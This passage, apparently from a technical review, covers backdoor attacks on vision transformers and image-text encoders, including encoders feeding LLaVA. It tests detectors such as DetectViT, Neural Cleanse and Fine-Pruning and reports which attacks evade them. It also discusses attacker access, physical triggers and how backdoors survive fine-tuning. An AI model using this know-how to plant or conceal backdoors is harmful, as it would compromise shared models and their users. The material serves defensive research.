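To set the thresholds, the defender computes both scores on 64 to 128 images that are presumably clean. These images don't have to resemble the model's data. By default, the experimenters used iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Each threshold is the mean score on these images plus three standard deviations, and the detector flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

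Suppose a model has one layer, two heads and four patches. The table gives each head's attention weights on the four patches for three images.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Consistency | Entropy variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Prominent trigger in the last patch | 0.06, 0.02, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.998 | 0 |
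| Faint trigger everywhere | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.30 |

Suppose also that consistency on the calibration images has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so its threshold is 0.64, and that entropy variance has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so its threshold is 0.14. The clean image passes both tests. The prominent trigger fails only the consistency test, because both heads concentrate their attention to the same degree. The faint trigger fails only the entropy test, because one head spreads its attention evenly and the other concentrates its attention on a single patch.

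### How well the head comparison works

The experimenters tested four attacks with triggers in 5% of the test images. BadCLIP and BadVision attack models that combine images with text. BadCLIP uses a visible patch, and BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole image.

| Attack | Test images | Detected | False alarms | Detected by consistency alone | Detected by entropy variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
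| BadViT | Caltech-101 | 100.00% | 1.58% | 100.00% | 80.35% |
| TrojViT | Tiny ImageNet | 90.80% | 5.94% | 90.40% | 44.20% |
| BadCLIP | ImageNet | 100.00% | 0.17% | 100.00% | 89.52% |
| BadVision | COCO (captioned photographs) | 96.00% | 3.00% | 0.00% | 96.00% |

The last two columns fit the explanation of the two scores. Consistency accounts for nearly all of the detections for the three patch triggers and none for BadVision. However, the heads differ less on clean images than the explanation suggests. In the BadViT test, consistency in the layer where it was highest averaged 0.840 for clean images and 1.000 for triggered ones. For TrojViT the averages were 0.932 and 0.982, and this narrow gap probably explains why the detector missed about one in eleven triggered images.

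The appearance of a trigger doesn't always determine which score detects it. Five further tests had detection rates of 93.40% to 99.37% and false alarm rates of 0.64% to 7.11%. One of the attacks tested, DRUPE, uses a patch trigger, but almost all of its detections came from the entropy score. DRUPE trains the model to keep its internal representations of triggered images close to those of clean ones, which apparently made the heads less alike and their concentration less even.

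The detector is also fast, because the model computes the attention weights anyway. In the BadViT test it took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 0.669 seconds for patch processing, which runs the model on many altered copies. Another detector, BackdoorIDS, tracks how the model's output features change as more of the image is removed. It caught 80.79% of BadViT's triggered images but only 5.00% of TrojViT's. The experimenters had planted TrojViT's backdoor in the classifier, after the point where BackdoorIDS measures features.

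False alarms matter a lot when triggers are rare. The BadViT test had 458 triggered images and 8,686 clean ones. The head comparison caught all 458 triggered images and wrongly flagged about 137 clean ones, while patch processing caught about 415 and wrongly flagged about 1,600. If only one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, even the head comparison would raise about 16 false alarms for every trigger it found.

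Its false alarm rate also depends heavily on the calibration images. If clean scores followed a bell curve with the calibration set's mean and spread, each three-standard-deviation rule would flag less than 0.15% of clean images. The measured rates were mostly much higher, probably because clean test images don't score like photographs from another collection. With 128 calibration images from seven different sources, the ranges were:

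| Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100.00% | 1.58% to 9.39% |
| TrojViT | 89.20% to 93.00% | 3.66% to 13.73% |
| BadCLIP | 100.00% | 0.17% to 8.52% |
| BadVision | 91.00% to 97.00% | 0.16% to 5.84% |

The 0.17% for BadCLIP, which also appears in the paper's abstract, is the lowest of seven results, and the next lowest is 2.65%. Detection varied much less. A defender with some clean images from the model's own task could presumably set better thresholds, although the method is meant for defenders who have none.

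### Are the signals unavoidable?

*DetectViT* also tests attackers who know about the detector and train the model to keep one or both scores low. It describes the two signals as "unavoidable fingerprints" of backdoors in vision transformers that an attacker can't suppress without destroying the attack. In the table, clean performance is accuracy, except for BadVision, where it is a caption-quality score.

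| Attack | Score kept low | Detected | Attack success | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | Neither | 100.00% | 100.00% | 83.04 |
| BadViT | Consistency | 100.00% | 99.84% | 81.67 |
| BadViT | Both | 100.00% | 100.00% | 40.66 |
| BadCLIP | Neither | 100.00% | 99.99% | 61.39 |
| BadCLIP | Consistency | 100.00% | 99.96% | 61.06 |
| BadCLIP | Both | 0.32% | 14.93% | 61.42 |
| BadVision | Neither | 96.00% | 99.00% | 85.40 |
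| BadVision | Entropy variance | 0.00% | 35.00% | 85.20 |
| BadVision | Both | 0.00% | 11.00% | 83.00 |

BadViT never evaded the detector, and trying to suppress both scores ruined the model. This is good evidence that a trigger optimised to capture attention is hard to hide from this detector. BadCLIP evaded it only by losing most of its effect. But one version of BadVision still worked on 35% of images while the detector caught none of them, and the captions were almost as good as before. That could still be useful to an attacker, so the claim is too strong even for the attacks in the paper.

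The results for TrojViT were identical whichever scores the attacker tried to suppress, because the training changed only the classifier and couldn't affect the attention weights. The experiment shows that a backdoor in the classifier doesn't protect an attention-grabbing trigger from detection, but it doesn't test whether an informed attacker could evade the detector.

More seriously, the tests left out backdoors that barely change attention. *DetectViT* cites AIBA, which Wang and colleagues designed to leave attention nearly unchanged, but doesn't test it. The tests also don't include WaNet or PASTA, an attack by Liu and colleagues. All three attacks have high success rates and change the average attention map very little.

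The detector might still catch some of them, because it compares individual heads instead of averaging over them. It also detected two faint triggers that cover the whole image, flagging 93.40% of images with a low-frequency pattern and 99.08% of those with an optimised blended one. But neither attack was designed to leave attention unchanged, so these results can't show that every successful backdoor disturbs the heads.

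The detector also needs a class token, because both scores use that token's attention. The experimenters leave models without one, such as Swin and LeViT, to future work. They also exclude backdoors that respond to a natural feature of unusual images instead of a pattern the attacker adds. The defender needs access to the attention weights, so someone who receives only labels from an online service can't use the detector.

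### Rebuilding the trigger from the model

Checking every image would be unnecessary if a defender could find the backdoor in the model beforehand. Neural Cleanse, a method developed for CNNs, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each candidate class $c$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that turn clean images into that class while covering as little as possible:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,t),\; c\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

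Here $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels it covers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, so that class should need an unusually small mask. The method expresses how much a class's mask size differs from the others as an anomaly index, and treats a value above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

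Yuan and colleagues ran this search on the first 40 ImageNet classes, which included the target class, "bullfrog".

| Model and trigger | Anomaly index | Class named | Mask size for that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, white square | 4.63 | Bullfrog | 244 |
| DeiT-T, white square | 2.74 | Bullfrog | 231 |
| DeiT-T, BadViT | 2.56 | Water ouzel (a bird) | 11 |

For the white squares, the search found the right class and a mask close to the trigger's true size of 256 pixels. For BadViT, it flagged the model but picked the wrong class, "water ouzel", whose mask was equivalent to 11 pixels. The mask for the true target, "bullfrog", was equivalent to 332 pixels. The real trigger covers 256 pixels and works on every image, so the search missed a smaller mask for "bullfrog".

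Yuan and colleagues count this as a successful detection of the backdoor that got the target wrong, but it may not be a detection at all. They don't report the same test on a DeiT-T without a backdoor, and a clean model might also have a tiny pattern that produces "water ouzel", like the adversarial patches that fool unaltered models. In that case, the anomaly index would have nothing to do with BadViT. Either way, a defender who trusted the result would repair the wrong class.

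### Pruning the backdoor away

Fine-Pruning is a method for removing a backdoor without identifying it. It deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, since some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then retrains the rest of the model. Yuan and colleagues applied it to the fully connected layers of a DeiT-T with a BadViT backdoor. When they pruned half the neurons in all 12 layers, the attack still worked every time, and clean accuracy fell from 72.23% to 66.68%.

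Heavier pruning reduced the model's accuracy well before it weakened the attack. At 70% pruning, the attack success rate was still 96.67%, but accuracy had fallen to 38.35%. The backdoor then failed quite suddenly between 76% and 77%, where the success rate fell from 54.26% to 19.47% while accuracy slipped from 18.46% to 16.78%. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure that fall or infer it from the small change in accuracy.

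Retraining reversed much of the damage from pruning. In the model with 77% of its neurons pruned, two epochs of retraining raised accuracy to 64.48% and lowered the attack success rate to 3.16%. After 14 epochs, accuracy was 68.67% and the attack success rate was 0.17%. Two epochs later, accuracy fell to 0.10%, the level of random guessing.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that Fine-Pruning is not effective against BadViT, because accuracy never returned to the original 72.02%. Their figures support a more favourable view, since the defence practically eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, provided the defender stopped before the collapse. The paper doesn't report retraining without pruning, so it isn't clear how much of the repair came from deleting neurons.

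### Looking for shortcuts in the weights

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* proposes a way to inspect a model without any images. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor may create a shortcut, in which an early layer already writes something that the classifier associates with the target class. In ordinary recognition, early layers should be less directly linked to any one class.

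To look for a shortcut, the method takes the classifier's weights for each class, $c_i$, and multiplies them by the output matrices $W$ of the first few layers. Large entries in $|c_i^{\top} W|$ mean that those layers can push directly towards class $i$. The method totals the entries above a threshold $t$ to give each class a score $s_i$, then checks whether the top class stands out:

$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max\big(\text{std of the other classes' scores},\; t\big)}$$

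It flags the model if $Z$ is above 3. For example, if the top two scores are 12 and 4, the other scores have a standard deviation of 2, and $t$ is less than 2, then $Z$ is 4 and the top class is suspicious.

The check takes about a minute per model. It easily detected the faint triggers WaNet and BPP over a wide range of thresholds and numbers of layers. SSBA, another faint trigger, was often borderline, and the check failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. Heat-map blocking had almost the opposite strengths, working well against a patch and poorly against WaNet. The experimenters acknowledge that an attacker with full control over training could bypass the check fairly easily.

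The failure on patches fits the same study's finding that a local trigger's signal reaches the class token late, so there may be no early shortcut to find. The study didn't include attention-maximising triggers, but the method would probably miss them too. DBIA, for instance, changes only layers after the last attention step, so it leaves the early matrices unchanged.

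## What access does an attacker need, and which systems are exposed?

An attacker has to compute the attention-maximising trigger, plant the backdoor, and later get the trigger into an image that the model processes. Computing the trigger requires only read access to the model's parameters. Planting the backdoor requires changing the model or its training data, and the published attacks differ mainly in which of these the attacker can change.

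### What each attack assumes

Lv and colleagues assume that DBIA's attacker is someone inside an online marketplace for models who takes another developer's published transformer, plants the backdoor and puts the altered copy back. The attacker needs no images from the model's task, but users have to accept the altered copy as the original. A user who compared the file's checksum with one from the original developer would notice the change.

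In BadViT, Yuan and colleagues assume that the attacker has a full copy of the pretrained model and part of its training data, but can't interfere with the training procedure. The attacker alters some of the images and labels, and the victim plants the backdoor by training on them. Verifying a checksum of the pretrained model would therefore not help against this attack.

Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker using TrojViT can either change a few of the model's parameters in a computer's memory or publish a backdoored model as its developer. They consider poisoning the training data less realistic, because attackers rarely have the original training set and a scan of the data may remove the altered images.

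| Attack | Access to the victim's parameters | Images the attacker needs | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBIA | Full copy | Unrelated images | The published model |
| BadViT | Full copy | Part of the training data | Training images and labels |
| TrojViT | Full copy | A few test images | Stored parameters or the published model |
| Megatron | None (uses a substitute model) | Some of the training data | Training images only |

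A plain white square requires less access than any of these triggers because an attacker who can poison enough training data doesn't need access to the model.

### Why shared models help the attacker

To optimise a trigger for attention, an attacker needs the model's attention weights and their gradients. An online service that returns only labels reveals neither, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed with text models that the labels don't determine the attention map. An attacker without access to the model's internals therefore needs a substitute model, as in Megatron. The substitute should probably be another transformer, since Lv and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial images transfer poorly between transformers and CNNs.

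An attacker often doesn't need a substitute model, because they can download the same pretrained model as the victim. The ImageNet transformers that Lv and colleagues attacked came from public repositories. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, attribute such sharing to the expense of training. CLIP, a widely used model that relates images to text, learned from more than 400 million image-caption pairs, and few developers can afford to repeat that training. An attacker could therefore plausibly read the model's parameters, but they would still have to get a poisoned dataset or an altered model into use.

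### Uploaded files and cameras

DBIA, BadViT and TrojViT all add the trigger to the image file. This is realistic for an attacker who uploads pictures to an online service and controls every pixel. But the service's routine processing can remove the trigger. A common procedure for ImageNet models shrinks a square photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. The crop removes 16 pixels from each edge, enough to delete a 16-pixel trigger in the corner.

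A camera introduces more changes. If a printed trigger fills a 16-by-16-pixel patch from two metres away, it covers only 8 by 8 pixels from four metres. Yuan and colleagues tested triggers as small as 4 by 4 pixels, but they generated a new trigger for each size, so the results don't show what happens when a trigger shrinks after training. Printing and lighting also alter colours and contrast. This could make BadViT much less effective, because fainter versions of the trigger hardly ever activated a backdoor planted with the full-strength one.

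*FIGhost* (2025), a study of backdoors in traffic-sign recognition, describes pixel-level triggers as difficult to use in the physical world and easily disrupted by their surroundings. Physical triggers also give the attacker less control over timing, because a sticker on a sign affects every vulnerable system that passes until someone goes back to remove it.

Optimised patterns can still work when printed, as Brown and colleagues' "toaster" sticker did after being optimised over many positions, sizes and rotations. DBIA, BadViT and TrojViT do not include such variations in their objectives, so their digital success rates are weak evidence of how printed versions would perform.

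Simple objects have worked better as triggers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that sunglasses, stickers and similar triggers often work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. *SecureGaze* (2025) describes a gaze-estimation model trained on images with digitally added triggers. A strip of real white tape on a person's face then activated the backdoor.

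### Position, size and viewing angle

Some of the most detailed recent tests involve object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR, a detector that passes an image through a convolutional network and then a transformer. They compared a plain patch that always appeared in the top left corner during training with photographs of a mug, taken from several angles and inserted at varying positions and sizes.

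The table averages success rates over six attack goals, such as relabelling objects, hiding them or making the detector report objects that aren't there. To average over positions, the experimenters moved the trigger across each image in 50-pixel steps.

| Trigger size and position in testing | Plain patch, trained in one corner | DETOUR's mug |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels, top left corner | 94.37% | 94.16% |
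| 50 pixels, average over positions | 20.54% | 91.35% |
| 70 pixels, top left corner | 90.25% | 94.08% |
| 70 pixels, average over positions | 19.41% | 87.35% |

Most papers on backdoors report the kind of result in the first row, where the two attacks do equally well. But the plain patch's success rate falls by more than three quarters when the patch can appear anywhere. The size of the drop also depends on the attacker's goal. Averaged over positions, the plain patch succeeded 4.45% of the time when the goal was to make the detector label every object "person", and 58.25% of the time for one of the goals that create false objects.

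Small shifts mattered much less. In a separate test near the corner used in training, the attack succeeded about 83% of the time on average whether the trigger moved in steps of two, three or four pixels, so it didn't have to line up with a patch grid. This may not hold for a plain ViT, because DETR passes the image through a convolutional network before the transformer.

Resizing the trigger weakened the attack more. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a 50-pixel trigger that replaced part of the image, and the trigger worked 87% of the time at that size. Enlarging it to 100 pixels lowered the rate to about 70%, and shrinking it to 10 pixels lowered the rate to less than 10%. An attacker would therefore have more trouble with a distant trigger, which looks smaller, than with a close one.

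DETOUR's flexibility required an attacker who controls the whole training process and places the trigger in 30% or 70% of the training images, depending on the goal. On clean images, the detector's average precision (a combined score for finding and labelling objects) was 72.24 before the attack. Across the six goals, it averaged 69.94 with DETOUR and 71.03 with the plain patch, though a single goal accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two attacks.

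The main experiments also used real photographs of a mug, but pasted into existing pictures. These experiments cover variation in angle, size and position, but not the lighting of a real scene or the effects of filming the trigger.

*CIS-BA* (2025) tested attacks on two versions of the YOLO detector using video. The attacks succeeded almost every time across four videos with varied lighting, angles and distances. In two other videos with more extreme angles and longer distances, success fell by only 5%. The paper attributes this to its trigger, which was a spatial relationship between objects instead of a visual pattern. But an optimised patch seen from the side would lose much of the detail that the model learned.

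Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, criticise earlier attacks on object detectors for unrealistic assumptions and a lack of physical tests. Their method penalises the detector during training for recognising the true class of an object with the trigger. They report that it transfers from synthetic to physical triggers better than earlier attacks. BadDet+, DETOUR and CIS-BA do not optimise triggers for attention, but together they suggest that physical backdoors are feasible when the attacker plans for changing conditions. The published attention-maximising attacks were not designed for such conditions.

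### Fine-tuning by the user

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own images, which may weaken a backdoor. *DetectViT* states that backdoors in pretrained models can survive fine-tuning, and cites BadViT and TrojViT among its examples. Yuan and colleagues also poisoned each new training set in their transfer experiments, so those experiments don't support that claim.

Lv and colleagues didn't fine-tune DBIA's models after the attack. A user who needs different classes would replace the classifier, which would remove the target label, "matchstick." DBIA alters layers before the classifier, so an image with the trigger might still produce unusual features, but the attacker could no longer be sure which label they would lead to. The trigger might also keep attracting attention, since Yuan and colleagues found that their ImageNet trigger did so on images from three other datasets.

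### BadCLIP and image-text models

An attacker can reach more systems by planting the backdoor in an image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into vectors for other components to use. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained together to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. It can then classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a car".

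Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP*, optimised a patch trigger to bring any picture closer to the target's captions. In slightly simplified form, this part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{x'} \log \frac{e^{\,s(x',\,c_T)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\,s(x',\,c)/\tau}}, \qquad s(x', c) = f_v(x') \cdot f_t(c)$$

Here $f_v$ and $f_t$ are the image and text encoders, $c_T$ is a caption for the target, and the sum in the denominator runs over all captions in the batch. The constant $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Other terms move the stamped picture's vector towards those of real photographs of the target and away from those of other classes.

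Giving stamped pictures nearly the same vectors as real photographs is meant to protect the backdoor from later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on clean data teaches the model to match pictures of bananas with captions about bananas. If a stamped picture's vector is close to a real banana's, this training strengthens the link the attacker wants instead of breaking it. Liang and colleagues report that after fine-tuning defences, their attack's success rate was 45.3 percentage points higher than those of leading earlier attacks. *BadCLIP++* (2026) develops the idea further and reports near-perfect success with 0.3% of the training data poisoned, in tests that included 19 defences.

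For their BadCLIP attack, Liang and colleagues assume access to CLIP's parameters and pretraining data, although the attacker in their method collects similar image-caption pairs. A different attack, also named *BadCLIP* (2024), requires full knowledge of the pretrained model too, which its paper lists as a limitation.

The objectives that Liang and colleagues describe for BadCLIP do not include attention, but their trigger drew nearly all of the attention heads to the same region in *DetectViT*'s tests. This was a side effect of optimising for the target's meaning.

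### BadVision and language models that take images

Models such as LLaVA answer questions about pictures by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, alters only the encoder. It makes the encoder's output for any picture with the trigger resemble its output for one target image, so the language model describes the target image instead and can continue the mistake through a conversation.

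Liu and Zhang first optimised a faint pattern over the whole picture to bring the picture's features close to the target's, without changing the encoder. They then fine-tuned the encoder to strengthen this effect while keeping its output on clean pictures close to the original. A third loss term trained the encoder not to respond to other adversarial patterns. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but no data from its original training. Liu and Zhang used 5,000 unrelated photographs, much as DBIA uses a stand-in dataset.

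The next table gives results on COCO photographs, with a cat on a carpet as the target. Similarity is the cosine between the picture's features and the target's, and success means that the caption described the target. The "pattern only" columns give results for a separate adversarial pattern used on an unaltered encoder.

| Encoder and language model | Similarity, clean picture | Similarity, pattern only | Similarity, BadVision | Success, pattern only | Success, BadVision |
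|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 | 0.286 | 0.548 | 0.850 | 21% | 100% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | 0.506 | 0.542 | 0.759 | 3% | 99% |

LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of 77.6% relative to normal with the trigger present, compared with 1.4 points without it. The backdoor also worked every time in the larger LLaVA-13B, with no further training. It can transfer this way because the attack needs only the encoder, and developers often keep a shared encoder frozen while they train the rest of the system. Training with a frozen encoder can't remove the backdoor, though fine-tuning the encoder might weaken it.

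BadCLIP was much less useful for this purpose. When Liu and Zhang tried to use it to imitate a particular image, average similarity to that image rose only from 0.232 to 0.244 in one CLIP encoder. Changing which caption matches a picture is easier than controlling the detailed features a language model receives. Lyu also planted backdoors in models that generate text from images, without using the models' original training data.

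BadVision doesn't optimise attention either, though its trigger affected some heads much more than others in *DetectViT*'s tests. An attention-maximising trigger might not be enough to attack an encoder that feeds a language model. Liu and Zhang point out that the language model receives the encoder's hidden states, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, instead of one short summary. If those states include the patch tokens, residual connections could carry the background to the language model, as they can to Swin's classifier.

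### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

Lv and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues all describe experiments on models that they attacked themselves. None of them reports anyone using an attention-maximising trigger against a deployed system. Their scenarios are plausible because developers share and reuse pretrained models, but the experiments can't show whether anyone has carried out such an attack.
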